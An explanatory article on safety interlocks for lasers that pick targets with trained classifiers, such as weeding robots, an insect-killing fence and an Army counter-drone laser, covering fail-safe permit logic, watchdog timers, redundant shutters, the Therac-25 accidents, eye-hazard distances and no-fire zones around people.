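# Safety interlocks for AI-controlled lasers: no-fire zones, human detection and sensor disagreement

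## Lasers that choose their own targets, and how they hurt people

Some machines now use trained software to pick a target and fire a laser at it. Farmers use them on weeds, engineers have built them to target mosquitoes and crop pests, and the US Army has one that shoots down small drones. All of them work on open ground or in open air, where people and aircraft can appear without warning.

The *targeting classifier* determines what counts as a target and where it is. A second part, the *interlock*, is a safety function that keeps the beam off unless stated conditions hold. Interlocks, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven when its door opens, are much older than machine learning. Using one with a machine that picks its own targets many times a second is new.

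### The machines

Laser weeders are already sold commercially. Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, has more than 175 working in 15 countries, according to *AI-powered LaserWeeder scans 150 million images to identify weeds* (Loria, 2026). A tractor carries the six-metre model over the crop rows. Its specification, Carbon Robotics' *LaserWeeder G2 600*, lists 24 diode lasers of 240 watts each, 36 cameras and a rate of more than 8,000 weeds a minute. It includes a warning of invisible radiation but doesn't give the wavelength. Diode lasers typically emit at 940 or 980 nanometres (nm), in the near-infrared just beyond red, according to *Laser Weeding With Small Autonomous Vehicles* (Andreasen, Scholle and Saberi, 2022). An earlier model, described in Carbon Robotics' *Laserweeding technology*, had thirty 150-watt carbon dioxide lasers instead, which emit at around 10,000 nm.

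The best-known insect-killing laser is the Photonic Fence, a pair of towers with a sheet of infrared light between them. *An optical system to detect, surveil, and kill flying insect vectors* reports the first tests of a field-sized version, which spanned 30 metres. An insect that crosses the sheet casts a silhouette. One module detects the movement, and others track and identify the insect before a low-power laser fires. The fence is still experimental.

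The counter-drone laser is by far the strongest of the group. The Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser is a vehicle-mounted weapon in the 20-kilowatt class, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. clears high energy laser counter drone system for domestic airspace defense* (2026). Radar finds the drone, then optical and infrared sensors follow it. The laser's maker, AeroVironment, describes the light source as a near-infrared fibre laser with an invisible beam in *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026). A human operator presses the fire button, so it is less autonomous than a weeder. The military first used it to down drones at the Mexican border on 25 and 26 August 2026, and brought down 11 in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026).

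Telescope lasers are an older, related technology. Large observatories point a yellow-orange beam of roughly 20 watts, at 589 nm, into the upper atmosphere, where it makes a layer of sodium atoms glow. Astronomers use the glowing spot as an artificial star to measure and cancel the blur caused by the air. They choose the target themselves, without a classifier, but the beam crosses airspace, so observatories have long fitted it with automatic cut-offs that trigger when an aircraft comes near. The counter-drone laser has a similar cut-off. According to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026), it shut the system down in a March 2026 test when a distant aircraft came within one degree of the laser's aim.

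### One firing cycle

The cycle is clearest in the weeder because the machine repeats it so often. First, a single shutter signal triggers the lights and cameras together, so every picture has the same illumination at any hour. Then one neural network separates weeds from crop, and a second aims one of the module's two lasers, as Carbon Robotics' chief executive explained in Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*. In the company's first machine, two mirrors steered the beam, and a camera looked along the beam's path at whatever the laser was about to hit, according to ASME's *Whacking Weeds with Lasers*.

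At this point the machine has a target and an aim, but it should not yet have a beam. The fourth step is a request for permission, and this is where the interlock begins. AeroVironment has published a list of the checks its counter-drone laser runs at each press of the button:

- whether the laser points away from protected "keep-out" zones
- whether the internal subsystems are within safe limits
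- whether the system has a proper lock on a target
- whether the interlock switches are engaged
- whether the software safety checks pass

AeroVironment calls each check a "vote", and a single no keeps the laser off. A signal that can do this is a *veto*. If nothing vetoes the shot, the laser fires. ASME reports that the first machine needed about 300 milliseconds for a day-old weed. The current one must be quicker, because at 8,000 weeds a minute, each of its 24 lasers has only 180 milliseconds per weed, including aiming.

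In the last step of the cycle, the system should check whether the pulse hit the weed, which matters to the farmer, and whether the beam then shut off, which matters to anyone standing nearby. The interlock should confirm the shutoff without relying on the targeting software.

The classifier outputs a label, such as "weed", and a position. Both can be correct and the shot still dangerous, for example when the weed is beside someone's boot. The target can also be misidentified even when the shot is safe. In February 2026, US border officers used a borrowed military laser on an object near El Paso that later reports identified as Mylar balloons, and soon afterwards troops shot down a drone belonging to the border agency, according to DefenseScoop. An interlock that checks only for people and aircraft in the beam's path could have worked correctly and still permitted both shots.

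In practice, the targeting system and the interlock are less separate than this. The third item on AeroVironment's list, the lock on a target, depends on the targeting system, so one of the safety checks relies on the system that the interlock is supposed to check. The weeder gives another reason to keep the two apart. Loria describes a feature that lets a grower change the weeder's targeting model on the spot by uploading two or three pictures, which is useful for unusual weeds. But the classifier in the field may then differ from the one that was tested, and any safety function that relied on it would change too.

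### What the beam does to a body

Light between 400 and 1,400 nm passes through the clear front of the eye, and the cornea and lens focus it on the retina, which makes it especially dangerous. A wide-open pupil is about 7 millimetres across, and the eye can focus a parallel beam of that width to a spot of perhaps 20 micrometres. The spot's area is about 120,000 times smaller than the pupil's, so the light is that many times more concentrated on the retina than when it reached the face. The retina cannot repair itself, as Andreasen and colleagues point out, so the damage may be permanent. It is worst in the small central region that people use for reading and recognising faces.

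The University of Minnesota's laser safety glossary (2026) defines visible light as ending at 700 nm. A beam between 700 and 1,400 nm is therefore invisible but still reaches the retina. The counter-drone laser works in this band, and the current weeder very probably does too.

Beyond 1,400 nm, water in the tears and cornea absorbs the light before it reaches the retina. The heat can instead cloud the cornea or roughen its surface. Carbon Robotics' switch from carbon dioxide lasers to diodes therefore probably moved the main hazard from the cornea to the retina, where injury is worse. The Photonic Fence's developers moved away from the retinal hazard. Keller, Leahy and colleagues (2016), in *Laser induced mortality of Anopheles stephensi mosquitoes*, fired pulses shorter than 25 milliseconds at anaesthetised mosquitoes and found green and far-infrared light more lethal than near- and mid-infrared.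 Green light reaches the retina, but the field version uses a wavelength that its developers call retina-safe. That term covers only the retina. *Weed Control with Laser* (Andreasen, 2023) warns that a weeding laser at 2,000 nm, well outside the retinal band, can still blind and burn people.

Reflected laser light can hurt people who never look into the laser itself. A rough stone scatters the light in all directions, so it weakens quickly with distance, but a smooth surface reflects it as a beam. Ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on, or nearly 10 watts of a 240-watt beam. It reflects more when the light hits at a slant, which also sends the reflection sideways, where it could reach a bystander. Andreasen and colleagues recommend putting screens and curtains around the target area to catch such reflections.

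The same review also covers skin burns and fire. Skin burns come mostly from heat, in exposures longer than about 10 milliseconds. Unlike the other hazards, fire can start after the machine has gone, because straw or dry leaves can hold a hidden spark, as farmers know from flame weeding. The review therefore advises against leaving a laser weeder to work unwatched at night.

### How much light is too much

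Safety standards set a *maximum permissible exposure* (MPE), the highest exposure of eye or skin that they accept. Miller, a maker of welding equipment, defines it in a safety manual as the level an unprotected person can receive "without adverse biological changes in the eye or skin". It depends on wavelength and on duration. For visible light and exposures from a fraction of a millisecond to ten seconds, the usual formula for the eye is

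$$H = 18\,t^{0.75}\ \text{joules per square metre},$$

with $t$ in seconds. People blink or turn away from a bright light within about a quarter of a second. Putting $t = 0.25$ into the formula gives 6.4 joules per square metre, or an average of 25 watts per square metre over that time. Across a 7-millimetre pupil this comes to one thousandth of a watt, and that is where the limit for a class 2 laser, the class of many laser pointers, comes from.

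| Class | Power (continuous beam) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too low to exceed the MPE in foreseeable use, or a stronger laser inside a sealed housing | None in normal use |
| 2 | Visible, up to 1 milliwatt | Blinking protects the eye |
| 3R | Visible, up to 5 milliwatts (other limits for invisible light) | Small risk from staring into the beam |
| 3B | Up to 0.5 watts | The direct beam and mirror-like reflections injure the eye |
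| 4 | Above 0.5 watts | Scattered light can injure too; burns skin and starts fires |

The weeder carries a class 4 label. At 940 nm, the maximum permissible exposure (MPE) is about three times that for visible light, or about 3 milliwatts through the pupil for a quarter of a second. The 10-watt reflection from a piece of glass is more than three thousand times that limit if all of it enters the eye. The beam spreads as it travels, and its intensity falls below the MPE beyond the *hazard distance*.

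A beam below the MPE can still cause an accident. SLAC's *Laser Hazards, Classification, and General Requirements* (2026) notes that visible light too weak to damage tissue can cause glare, afterimages and brief flash-blindness. These effects are a nuisance in an office but could be disastrous for a pilot on approach, which is one reason observatories worry about aircraft.

### Beam off

A laser is much easier to stop safely than a self-driving car. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, and the car behind may run into it. A laser's *safe state*, the condition a machine falls back to when something is wrong, is beam off and energy blocked. A diode laser goes dark almost as soon as its current stops, and the relays or shutters that ensure the beam is off add milliseconds. The interruption almost never leaves anyone worse off. The exceptions are a fire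 that has already started and, for a counter-drone laser, a hostile drone that keeps flying.

But the beam can injure an eye before a cut-off that works in milliseconds can act. If the weeder's full beam or its reflection from the glass entered an eye, the exposure would pass the MPE in less than a microsecond. The MPE is roughly ten times below the level at which injury becomes likely, but that margin makes little difference at this speed. The blink reflex doesn't help either, because it takes longer than the 180 milliseconds the weeder spends on a weed, and an invisible beam doesn't trigger it. Bystanders also get no cue to step back, and Andreasen and colleagues remark that people may ignore a danger they cannot see. The cut-off therefore protects only people whom the machine detects before the beam can reach them. If someone is already in the path, the interlock has to prevent the pulse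 from starting.

That job falls to the *human-detection channel*, the sensor, processing and output that can stop the laser because a person is or may be in danger. The channel can produce a *missed person*, when it fails to report somebody who is in danger, or a *false stop*, when it keeps the laser from firing although nobody is in danger. With a given sensor, making the channel more sensitive reduces missed persons but increases false stops, and every later choice about zones, sensors and resets involves the same tradeoff.

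Wrongly allowing a pulse is much worse than wrongly refusing one, but the weeder's pace makes it hard to have the channel stop the laser at the slightest doubt. At 8,000 weeds a minute, the weeder fires 480,000 times an hour, so a channel that wrongly refused one pulse in 100,000 would still produce about five false stops an hour. Farmers won't notice if each false stop only spares a single weed, but if somebody has to walk out, inspect the machine and reset it each time, the crew will soon want the interlock switched off.

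## How an interlock grants or refuses each pulse

Designers make a laser weeder's interlock refuse by default so that it still decides safely when a cable has come loose or dust has covered a lens. The beam stays off unless the interlock issues a *permit*, a permission to fire that lapses within milliseconds if not renewed. The interlock issues permits only while it has fresh evidence that every condition for firing holds.

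### The rule

In logical notation, with $\land$ for "and", the rule is

$$\text{permit} = Q \land C \land A \land S \land H \land F.$$

$Q$ is a request from the targeting computer. The other letters are the safety conditions:

- $C$: the beam's path is clear of people
- $A$: the aim is inside its limits
- $S$: the sensors are healthy
- $H$: the housing is closed
- $F$: the target's position is fresh, meaning recent enough to act on

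If any of these is false, or simply missing, there is no permit.

A simpler rule would be to fire unless the machine sees a person. With $D$ for "person detected" and $\lnot$ for "not", that is

$$\text{permit} = Q \land \lnot D.$$

While everything works, the two rules treat people the same way. If the camera fails at noon, it detects nothing, so $D$ stays false and the simpler rule grants every request for the rest of the day. The strict rule keeps the beam off because it needs $C$ from the camera, and a failed camera can't supply it.

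Laser laboratories apply the strict rule to their doors. SLAC's *Laser Safety Systems Technical Basis Document* (2023), the rulebook of a US accelerator laboratory, requires door and cover switches that complete a circuit only when the door or cover is shut. A cut wire or unplugged connector has the same effect as an open door.

This behaviour is harder to get from a camera. Detection software finds no people in a black picture, so a dead camera passes if the designer treats "found nobody" as "path clear". A camera frozen on a picture of an empty field is worse, because the picture looks normal. The channel therefore needs evidence that it could have seen someone, such as a picture counter that keeps advancing, a plausible brightness, and a fixed mark at the edge of the view that the software finds in every picture. Its output should be "clear", "occupied" or "unknown", and only "clear" should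 count towards a permit.

The interlock refuses more pulses under the strict rule. If each of the five safety conditions could not be confirmed in one of every thousand checks, independently of the others, the weeder would skip about one pulse in 200, or 40 weeds a minute.

Here is the rule as a program, with round numbers chosen for illustration:

```
at power-up: lockout = TRUE, permit = none

every 2 ms:
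    if the light sensor or shutter sensor contradicts the last command:
        lockout = TRUE

    area_ok = path clear AND sensors healthy AND housing closed
    shot_ok = aim inside limits AND target fresh

    if lockout OR NOT area_ok OR NOT shot_ok:
        permit = none
    else if permit = none AND a new request has arrived:
        permit = this aim, this energy, lapses in 4 ms
    else if permit exists AND aim unchanged AND energy not used up:
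        renew permit for 4 ms
    else:
        permit = none

    shutter open   = area_ok AND NOT lockout
    driver enabled = permit exists
```

The program starts in *lockout*, a stop that lasts until a person inspects and resets the machine. SLAC likewise recommends that its laser systems start in "Laser OFF" mode when someone first turns the master key.

### Permits that run out

If the program freezes just after enabling the driver (the electronics that feed current to the laser), it can't disable the driver again. A separate timer circuit between the interlock and the driver should therefore enforce the permit's expiry. Each completed pass through the program restarts the timer. If 4 milliseconds go by without a restart, the circuit cuts the current.

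Engineers call such a timer a *watchdog*. The program should restart the timer only at the end of a full pass, because one part can hang while another keeps running. SLAC's rules have the same effect. If the controller stops cycling, the shutters close and the lasers lose their permission. SLAC also suggests showing the failure with a warning sign that alternates between two messages while the controller runs and stays on one when it stops.

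Each permit covers one aim point, one energy and one moment. It covers only one aim point because the camera has cleared only the path to that point, not a path a few degrees to the side. The interlock should measure the mirror's angle with its own sensor, since a jammed mirror may not point where the targeting computer sent it. Every hazard calculation assumes a particular pulse energy, so the interlock ends the pulse once the permitted energy has been delivered, even if the target is still alive. To tie the permit to a moment, each request can carry a serial number that the interlock accepts only once, so that a delayed or repeated message can't reuse an old permit.

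The targeting computer may request a pulse or end one early, but it must not be able to create or extend a permit. Otherwise a single fault in the targeting software could select a wrong target and hold the beam on it. The targeting computer's wire should run to an input of the interlock, never directly to the driver.

SLAC's laboratories similarly use control shutters to run experiments and safety shutters to protect people, and SLAC recommends that the two share no hardware. Separating control from safety slows a weeder very little. If a tough weed needs a second pulse, the targeting computer sends a new request, and a 2-millisecond check takes about 1% of the 180 milliseconds available for each weed.

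### How quickly a check goes stale

The speed of the Photonic Fence, the experimental insect-killing laser, shows why permits have to be so short. Optica's *Bug-zapping Lasers Add New Weapon to our Insect-fighting Arsenal* (2016) reports that the system identifies the insect, a safety interlock confirms that no other creature is close enough to be hurt, and the laser fires, all in less than 100 milliseconds. Identification takes five wing beats, or about 27 milliseconds for one citrus pest, according to *Photonic fence for pest control 'now practical'* (2016). In the field-sized version, the pulse lasts 25 milliseconds.

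A person walking briskly, at 1.6 metres a second, moves 16 centimetres in 100 milliseconds and 4 centimetres during the pulse. The table shows how far that person can move between the last check of the path and the end of the pulse.

| Last check of the path | Age of the check when the pulse ends | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| When the system first picks up the insect | 100 ms | 16 cm |
| Just before the pulse | 25 ms | 4 cm |
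| Every 10 ms, also during the pulse | up to 10 ms | up to 1.6 cm |

These figures leave out the time that the sensor, the software and the cut-off need, so the real distances are longer.

The fence's active zone, its sheet of infrared light, is 3 metres high and 30 centimetres thick. Suppose the beam runs down the middle and the system checks the path once, at the start. A walker who crosses the edge just after that check reaches the beam 94 milliseconds later, when the laser may still be firing. If the insect flies near the edge, the walker gets there sooner. Optica's order, with the check between identification and firing, is much better, but the walker can still move 4 centimetres, enough to bring an eye from beside the beam into it.

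As with the weeder, a check during the pulse comes too late for someone already in the beam. The field version has a 25-watt laser with a wavelength of 1,550 nm. If its beam is 2.5 millimetres across, as in earlier laboratory tests, one pulse delivers about 13 joules per square centimetre, while the usual eye limit at this wavelength is about 1 joule per square centimetre for exposures this short. The pulse would pass that limit after 2 milliseconds, and the cameras that first locate objects in the zone take a picture only every 10 milliseconds.

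The interlock first checks when the request arrives, so that the machine doesn't aim at a target it can't shoot. It must check again after the mirrors have settled, immediately before emission, and keep checking until the pulse ends. During the pulse, the sensor has to watch a margin around the beam wide enough to cover the distance a person can move before the beam shuts off. After the pulse, the interlock confirms that the beam is off.

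*An optical system to detect, surveil, and kill flying insect vectors* reports that the fence shuts off if a large object enters the active zone. In 2016 the fence's developers proposed extending the watched area beyond the sides of the zone, so that a worker or farm animal would trigger the shut-off earlier. Each extra 16 centimetres would let the system detect a walking person 100 milliseconds sooner. Their field trial did little to test this protection, because the volunteer who sat in the enclosure with a patch of bare thigh as mosquito bait was outside the system's line of sight.

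The weeder's cycle is longer. In 180 milliseconds a person walks 29 centimetres, and the machine itself is moving too.

### Two ways to stop the light

The interlock needs two ways to cut the beam, and they should fail in different ways. Disabling the driver is fast, but a transistor that fails as a short circuit can keep the current flowing even after the interlock turns the driver off. A shutter is slower because it has to move, but it blocks the light even when the electronics have failed. SLAC requires safety shutters to close when they lose power or their control signal, and a spring can close them.

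EFCOG's *Guidance on Laser Safety Requirements* (2019), written by laser safety specialists from US Department of Energy sites, defines a fail-safe or redundant interlock as one in which a single component failure does not permit an unsafe condition. A machine with two cut-offs meets that definition only while both work. If the shutter sticks open and nobody notices, the driver is the only remaining protection, so each cut-off needs feedback that reveals when it has failed.

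SLAC recommends a position sensor at each end of the shutter's travel, and separate cables for the command and the reading. The controller then looks for three contradictions:

- both sensors report the shutter in place, one as closed and the other as open
- neither sensor finds it
- the shutter is not closed although the controller has told it to close

Any of them closes all the shutters and disables the power supplies. For the driver, a small light sensor inside the housing can confirm after each pulse that the beam has stopped.

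In a weeder, every pulse tests the driver this way. Normal operation doesn't test the shutter, which stays open, so it could be stuck for months without anyone noticing. The weeder could test the shutter while turning at the end of each row.

A stronger laser's beam can also drill through the shutter. For lasers above 10 kilowatts, like the Army's 20-kilowatt counter-drone laser, EFCOG recommends layered protection, such as several shutters in line or heat sensors. The weeder's 240-watt lasers are far weaker, but each would still fall into SLAC's strictest category, which begins at 100 watts of average power and requires an independent review of the interlock's logic. SLAC also requires two redundant shutters where a beam could travel out of a controlled area. Its rules apply to laboratories with walls and locked doors. A field has neither, so the case for duplication is stronger there.

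### Starting again

When the interlock skips a weed because the path was briefly unclear, it should resume on its own. A contradiction between a command and its feedback calls for a lockout, because one of the two protections may have failed. A person entering the beam's path during a pulse also justifies a lockout, because someone may be hurt and the margin was evidently too small.

SLAC requires interlock faults to *latch*, meaning that they stay in force after the cause is gone, except for some faults when workers have searched the area and are running the laser from outside. It also recommends that only an authorised person, identified by a badge for example, be able to clear a fault. The reset should only let the interlock evaluate requests again, not start the beam. When a worker asks to open a safety shutter, SLAC recommends about ten seconds of audible or visible warning before the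 shutter moves.

People bypass interlocks that interrupt them too often. LLNL's *Practical Tools for LSOs*, the abstract of a workshop for laser safety officers, lists bypassed interlocks and defeated enclosures among the problems that still recur in incidents. SLAC avoids such interruptions by arranging ordinary work so that it doesn't trip the interlock. A valid badge unlocks the laboratory door and makes the system ignore the door switch for up to about 20 seconds, provided that no dangerous light can reach the entrance. This wouldn't work on a farm, where workers can approach the machine from any side and no entrance is designed to be safe.

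### A robot that watches its speed

A condition on firing can look like protection for people but do something else, as in the weeding robot described in *TS-MAMP* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, August 2026). The robot is a cheap platform with a 50-watt laser and with motors and batteries from retired electric vehicles. The laser cannot fire when the robot has moved slower than 0.1 metres a second for longer than a set time, or when the detector finds no valid target. The stated aims are to avoid overheating one spot and to reduce unintended exposure.

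The speed condition mainly prevents overheating. It also gives people some protection, because they tend to approach a machine after it has stopped, for example to clear a jam, and the laser is off once the delay has passed. But it doesn't protect a worker walking beside the moving robot. If the speed reading comes from the wheels, it will also be wrong when they spin in mud.

The target condition keeps the laser from firing at bare soil, but it depends on the targeting classifier, which Shi and colleagues trained to recognise pak choi and four weeds, not people. Its precision on 67 test pictures was 84%, so roughly one detection in six was wrong. The condition would be met if the classifier mistook a boot for a weed, or if it correctly detected a weed with somebody's hand beside it.

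The robot has a request and a partial check on the target, but it lacks $C$, the evidence that the path is clear. Shi and colleagues describe no sensor for people. Instead, an enclosure around the laser and an operator who supervises the robot provide the protection. That may be adequate for a supervised prototype, but it would not be for a machine working alone.

### What happened when software replaced the interlocks

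The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Eleven hospitals and clinics had one, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what went wrong. The earlier Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

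The most important check was on the position of a turntable that moved equipment into the beam. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment, and that current was safe only with a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to be on. The same computer moved the turntable and checked its position.

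During setup, the program kept a counter and checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. In January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, an operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero. The program skipped the check, recorded no fault and turned on the full beam with the turntable in the lamp position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads, an older unit of radiation dose, instead of 86.

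This is the "fire unless a person is seen" rule in another form. The program treated the absence of a recorded fault as permission, so skipping a check had the same effect as passing it. If the program had required a fresh "turntable in position" signal, the beam would have stayed off when the check was skipped.

Outdated beam settings caused two radiation overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. When an operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, one part of the program positioned the turntable for the new type while another kept the beam settings for the old one, and nothing checked that the two matched. A permit tied to one energy and one configuration is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch.

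The feedback was also unreliable, because the chambers that measured the dose overloaded in the concentrated beam and showed a low reading. In Hamilton, Ontario, the display showed no dose, and the operator followed standard practice by pressing the "proceed" key four times after the first attempt. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is about 200. The machine allowed up to five restarts before it required a full reset, and operators had grown used to harmless stops. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make these faults require a full reset, but the company only reduced the number of restarts from five to three.

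The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-20, which had the same software error as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started practising on it, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the settings. The same error killed patients in Texas, but it was only a nuisance in Chicago because circuits independent of the software kept the beam off.

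After the Hamilton accident, a consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position. AECL did not fit one at the time, and four more overdoses followed. The eventual repairs included that sensor, a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. The old shutdown required three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds.

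Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing one bug at a time could not have made the Therac-25 safe, because "there will always be another bug". About three decades after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups on machines that still have them.

An interlock can include software. SLAC's systems mostly run on programmable controllers. For its most hazardous lasers, SLAC suggests safety versions of these controllers, with duplicated hardware and locked code, but warns that they add complexity and cost. A machine that has to recognise people in a field needs software. The watchdog timer, the driver's cut-off and the spring-loaded shutter work without it and can stop the beam when the software fails to renew a permit, but they can't correct software that wrongly reports a clear path.

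## No-fire geometry: where the beam may not point

Before an interlock can check that the beam's path is clear, its designers must work out the path's length and how much room to leave around it. From these they define *no-fire zones*, which are beam directions, places or times in which the machine must not fire. The geometry is simple, but the zones depend heavily on the wavelength, the lens and how long someone might spend in the beam.

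### How far the beam stays dangerous

A weeding laser shines through a lens that narrows the beam to a small spot on the plant. If nothing stops the light there, it spreads out again on the far side at the same angle. For a beam of width $b$ at the lens and a focal length $f$, the full angle of that cone, in radians, is about

$$\varphi = \frac{b}{f}.$$

At a distance $r$ beyond the focus, the cone is $\varphi r$ wide. A laser of power $P$ then has an average intensity of

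$$E = \frac{4P}{\pi \varphi^2 r^2}.$$

Setting $E$ equal to the MPE and solving for $r$ gives the hazard distance:

$$r = \frac{1}{\varphi}\sqrt{\frac{4P}{\pi \cdot \text{MPE}}}.$$

For example, a 100-watt laser with a 10-millimetre beam and a 300-millimetre lens has a cone angle of 1/30 of a radian, or about 2 degrees.

| Wavelength | MPE for the eye | Hazard distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,070 nm | 50 watts per square metre | 48 m |
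| 2,000 nm or longer | 1,000 watts per square metre | 11 m |

Both limits come from *Limits of exposure to laser radiation* (2013), guidelines from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP). At 1,070 nm the limit is five times that for visible light, because the pigment layer of the retina absorbs less light at this infrared wavelength. Above 1,400 nm the limit protects the front of the eye instead of the retina.

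The two limits apply to exposures of 10 seconds or more. Designers allow a quarter of a second for visible light, which would be too short for an invisible beam. According to *Laser Hazards*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, the committees behind the American laser standard chose 10 seconds as the worst case for infrared because natural eye movements dominate after that.

A shorter exposure has a higher limit. For a single pulse of a tenth of a second, ICNIRP's formulas give hazard distances of 27 metres at 1,070 nm and 2 metres at 2,000 nm. A designer can rely on these shorter distances only if the interlock is certain to end the pulse on time and the same person can't receive several pulses in a row.

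The formula also reproduces one of OSHA's published examples, in which a 100-watt laser at 1,064 nm with a 25-millimetre lens has a hazard distance of 6.3 metres. Without the lens, its narrow beam stays dangerous for 792 metres. The hazard distance is proportional to the focal length, so a short focal length makes a laser much safer at a distance. It grows only with the square root of the power. If one of the commercial weeder's 240-watt lasers emitted at 940 nm through the 300-millimetre lens, its hazard distance would be about 95 metres.

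These figures assume evenly spread light, but most laser beams are brightest in the middle. In *RISK ASSESSMENT METHOD FOR BACK-REFLECTIONS FROM SPACE DEBRIS IN HIGH-POWER LASER RANGING*, Scharring, Kästel and colleagues take the peak intensity as twice the average. That multiplies the hazard distance by $\sqrt{2}$, so 48 metres becomes 68. The designer has to add this correction if the manufacturer measured the beam's edge where the intensity has fallen to 13.5% of its peak. If the manufacturer used 37%, another common convention, the formula already gives the peak value.

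Augustoni (2005), in *Safety and Hazard Analysis for the Coherent/Acculite Laser*, calculates that ordinary binoculars with sevenfold magnification can increase the hazard 49 times, which makes the hazard distance up to seven times longer. A birdwatcher using them could be at risk more than 300 metres from the 1,070-nm laser.

The 11-metre hazard distance for the longer wavelength applies only to the eye. ICNIRP lowers the limit above 1,400 nm to 100 watts per square metre when more than a tenth of a square metre of skin is exposed for more than 10 seconds, which gives a hazard distance of 34 metres. This limit is meant to prevent heat stress, and full sunlight is about ten times as strong, so the eye distance is the more useful guide to injury.

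### Reflections from leaves, stones and metal

A weeder's beam points down, so the soil normally stops it within a metre. The light that escapes is mostly reflected light. For light scattered by a rough, perfectly white surface, the hazard distance is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{P}{\pi \cdot \text{MPE}}}.$$

For the 100-watt laser this is 80 centimetres at 1,070 nm and 18 centimetres at 2,000 nm, short enough for a housing to cover. A smooth flat surface preserves the beam's cone, so if it reflects a fraction $R$ of the light, the hazard distance is $\sqrt{R}$ times that of the direct beam. A surface tilted by 45 degrees reflects the beam horizontally, towards people, so the table uses that angle with typical reflectivities.

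| Surface | Share reflected | Hazard distance at 1,070 nm | Hazard distance at 2,000 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, rough stone | 100%, scattered | 0.8 m | 0.2 m |
| Film of water on a leaf | 3% | 8 m | 2 m |
| Piece of glass | 5% | 11 m | 2 m |
| Polished aluminium | 95% | 47 m | 10 m |

Even a wet leaf's 3% reflection matters, because the hazard distance scales with the square root of the reflected power. A smooth patch a millimetre or two wide can reflect the whole beam, since the target lies near the focus, where the beam may be no wider than that.

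The hazard distance also depends on the shape of the reflecting surface. A round drop of water shortens it by spreading the light widely. A concave metal surface (the inside of a drinks can, for example) can narrow the cone of reflected light and make the reflection dangerous at a greater distance than the direct beam.

A rough surface can still reflect part of a laser's light as a beam. Scharring and colleagues saw this in experiments with a large, rough target, as part of their work on lasers that track space debris, whose reflections could reach people on the ground. They warn that ordinary scattering data could therefore strongly underestimate the danger, and they treat every piece of debris as a perfect, flat mirror. The same assumption suits a field, where nobody can list every object in the soil. It means allowing for the full 48 metres in any direction in which light can leave the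 target area.

### Missed targets, slopes and tilt

A laser weeder that misses a weed hits the soil beside it, but when a laser misses a flying insect, there is nothing behind the target to stop the beam. Suppose the Photonic Fence's 25-watt beam started 2.5 millimetres wide and spread by a thousandth of a radian. A single 25-millisecond pulse would be dangerous to the eye out to about 6 metres. If a fault kept the laser on for 10 seconds, that distance would grow to about 175 metres, far beyond the 30 metres between the fence's towers. A solid backstop behind the target area would stop the beam in both cases.

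Sloping ground can remove a backstop that a designer has counted on. A laser 1 metre above the ground that fires sideways, 10 degrees below the horizontal, hits level ground 5.7 metres away. If the ground falls away by 5 degrees, the beam lands after 11 metres, and if it falls away by 10 degrees, the beam never reaches the ground. The same happens on a level field if the machine leans by 10 degrees and raises the beam to horizontal.

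A laser that fires almost straight down is much less sensitive to tilt and slope. From a height of 60 centimetres, a beam 25 degrees from the vertical lands 28 centimetres to the side. If the machine leans 15 degrees towards that side and the ground there falls away by 10 degrees, the distance grows to about 60 centimetres. The beam still hits the soil, but possibly outside the housing. The interlock therefore needs a tilt sensor and a tilt limit at which it blocks firing.

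### Building a zone around a person

Suppose now that a sensor has located a person and the beam has to pass beside them. The zone starts with the person's body and grows by one margin for each thing that could bring the beam and the body closer together:

$$m = h + w + R\,\varepsilon + u + vT.$$

Here $h$ is half the width of the body and $w$ is the distance from the beam's centre to where the light falls below the MPE. $R$ is the distance from the laser to the person, $\varepsilon$ is the pointing error in radians, and $u$ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position. The last term is the distance a person moving at speed $v$ covers during the *stop time* $T$, which runs from when the person becomes detectable until the beam is off.

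The next table shows this calculation for the 100-watt laser at 1,070 nm, for people 2 and 8 metres away. It assumes a beam that is brightest in the middle, a pointing error of half a degree, a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and a stop time of 0.2 seconds.

| Part of the zone | Person at 2 m | Person at 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Half the body's width | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Beam, out to the MPE | 5 cm | 19 cm |
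| Pointing error | 2 cm | 7 cm |
| Position uncertainty | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Movement during the stop time | 32 cm | 32 cm |
| Total on each side | 79 cm | 98 cm |
| Forbidden angle on each side | 22° | 7° |

The margin for the person's movement is the largest at both distances, so a faster cut-off would shrink the zone more than better aiming would. The beam's margin is larger than its nominal radius because the beam has no sharp edge. At 2 metres, the light still exceeds the MPE at nearly twice that radius.

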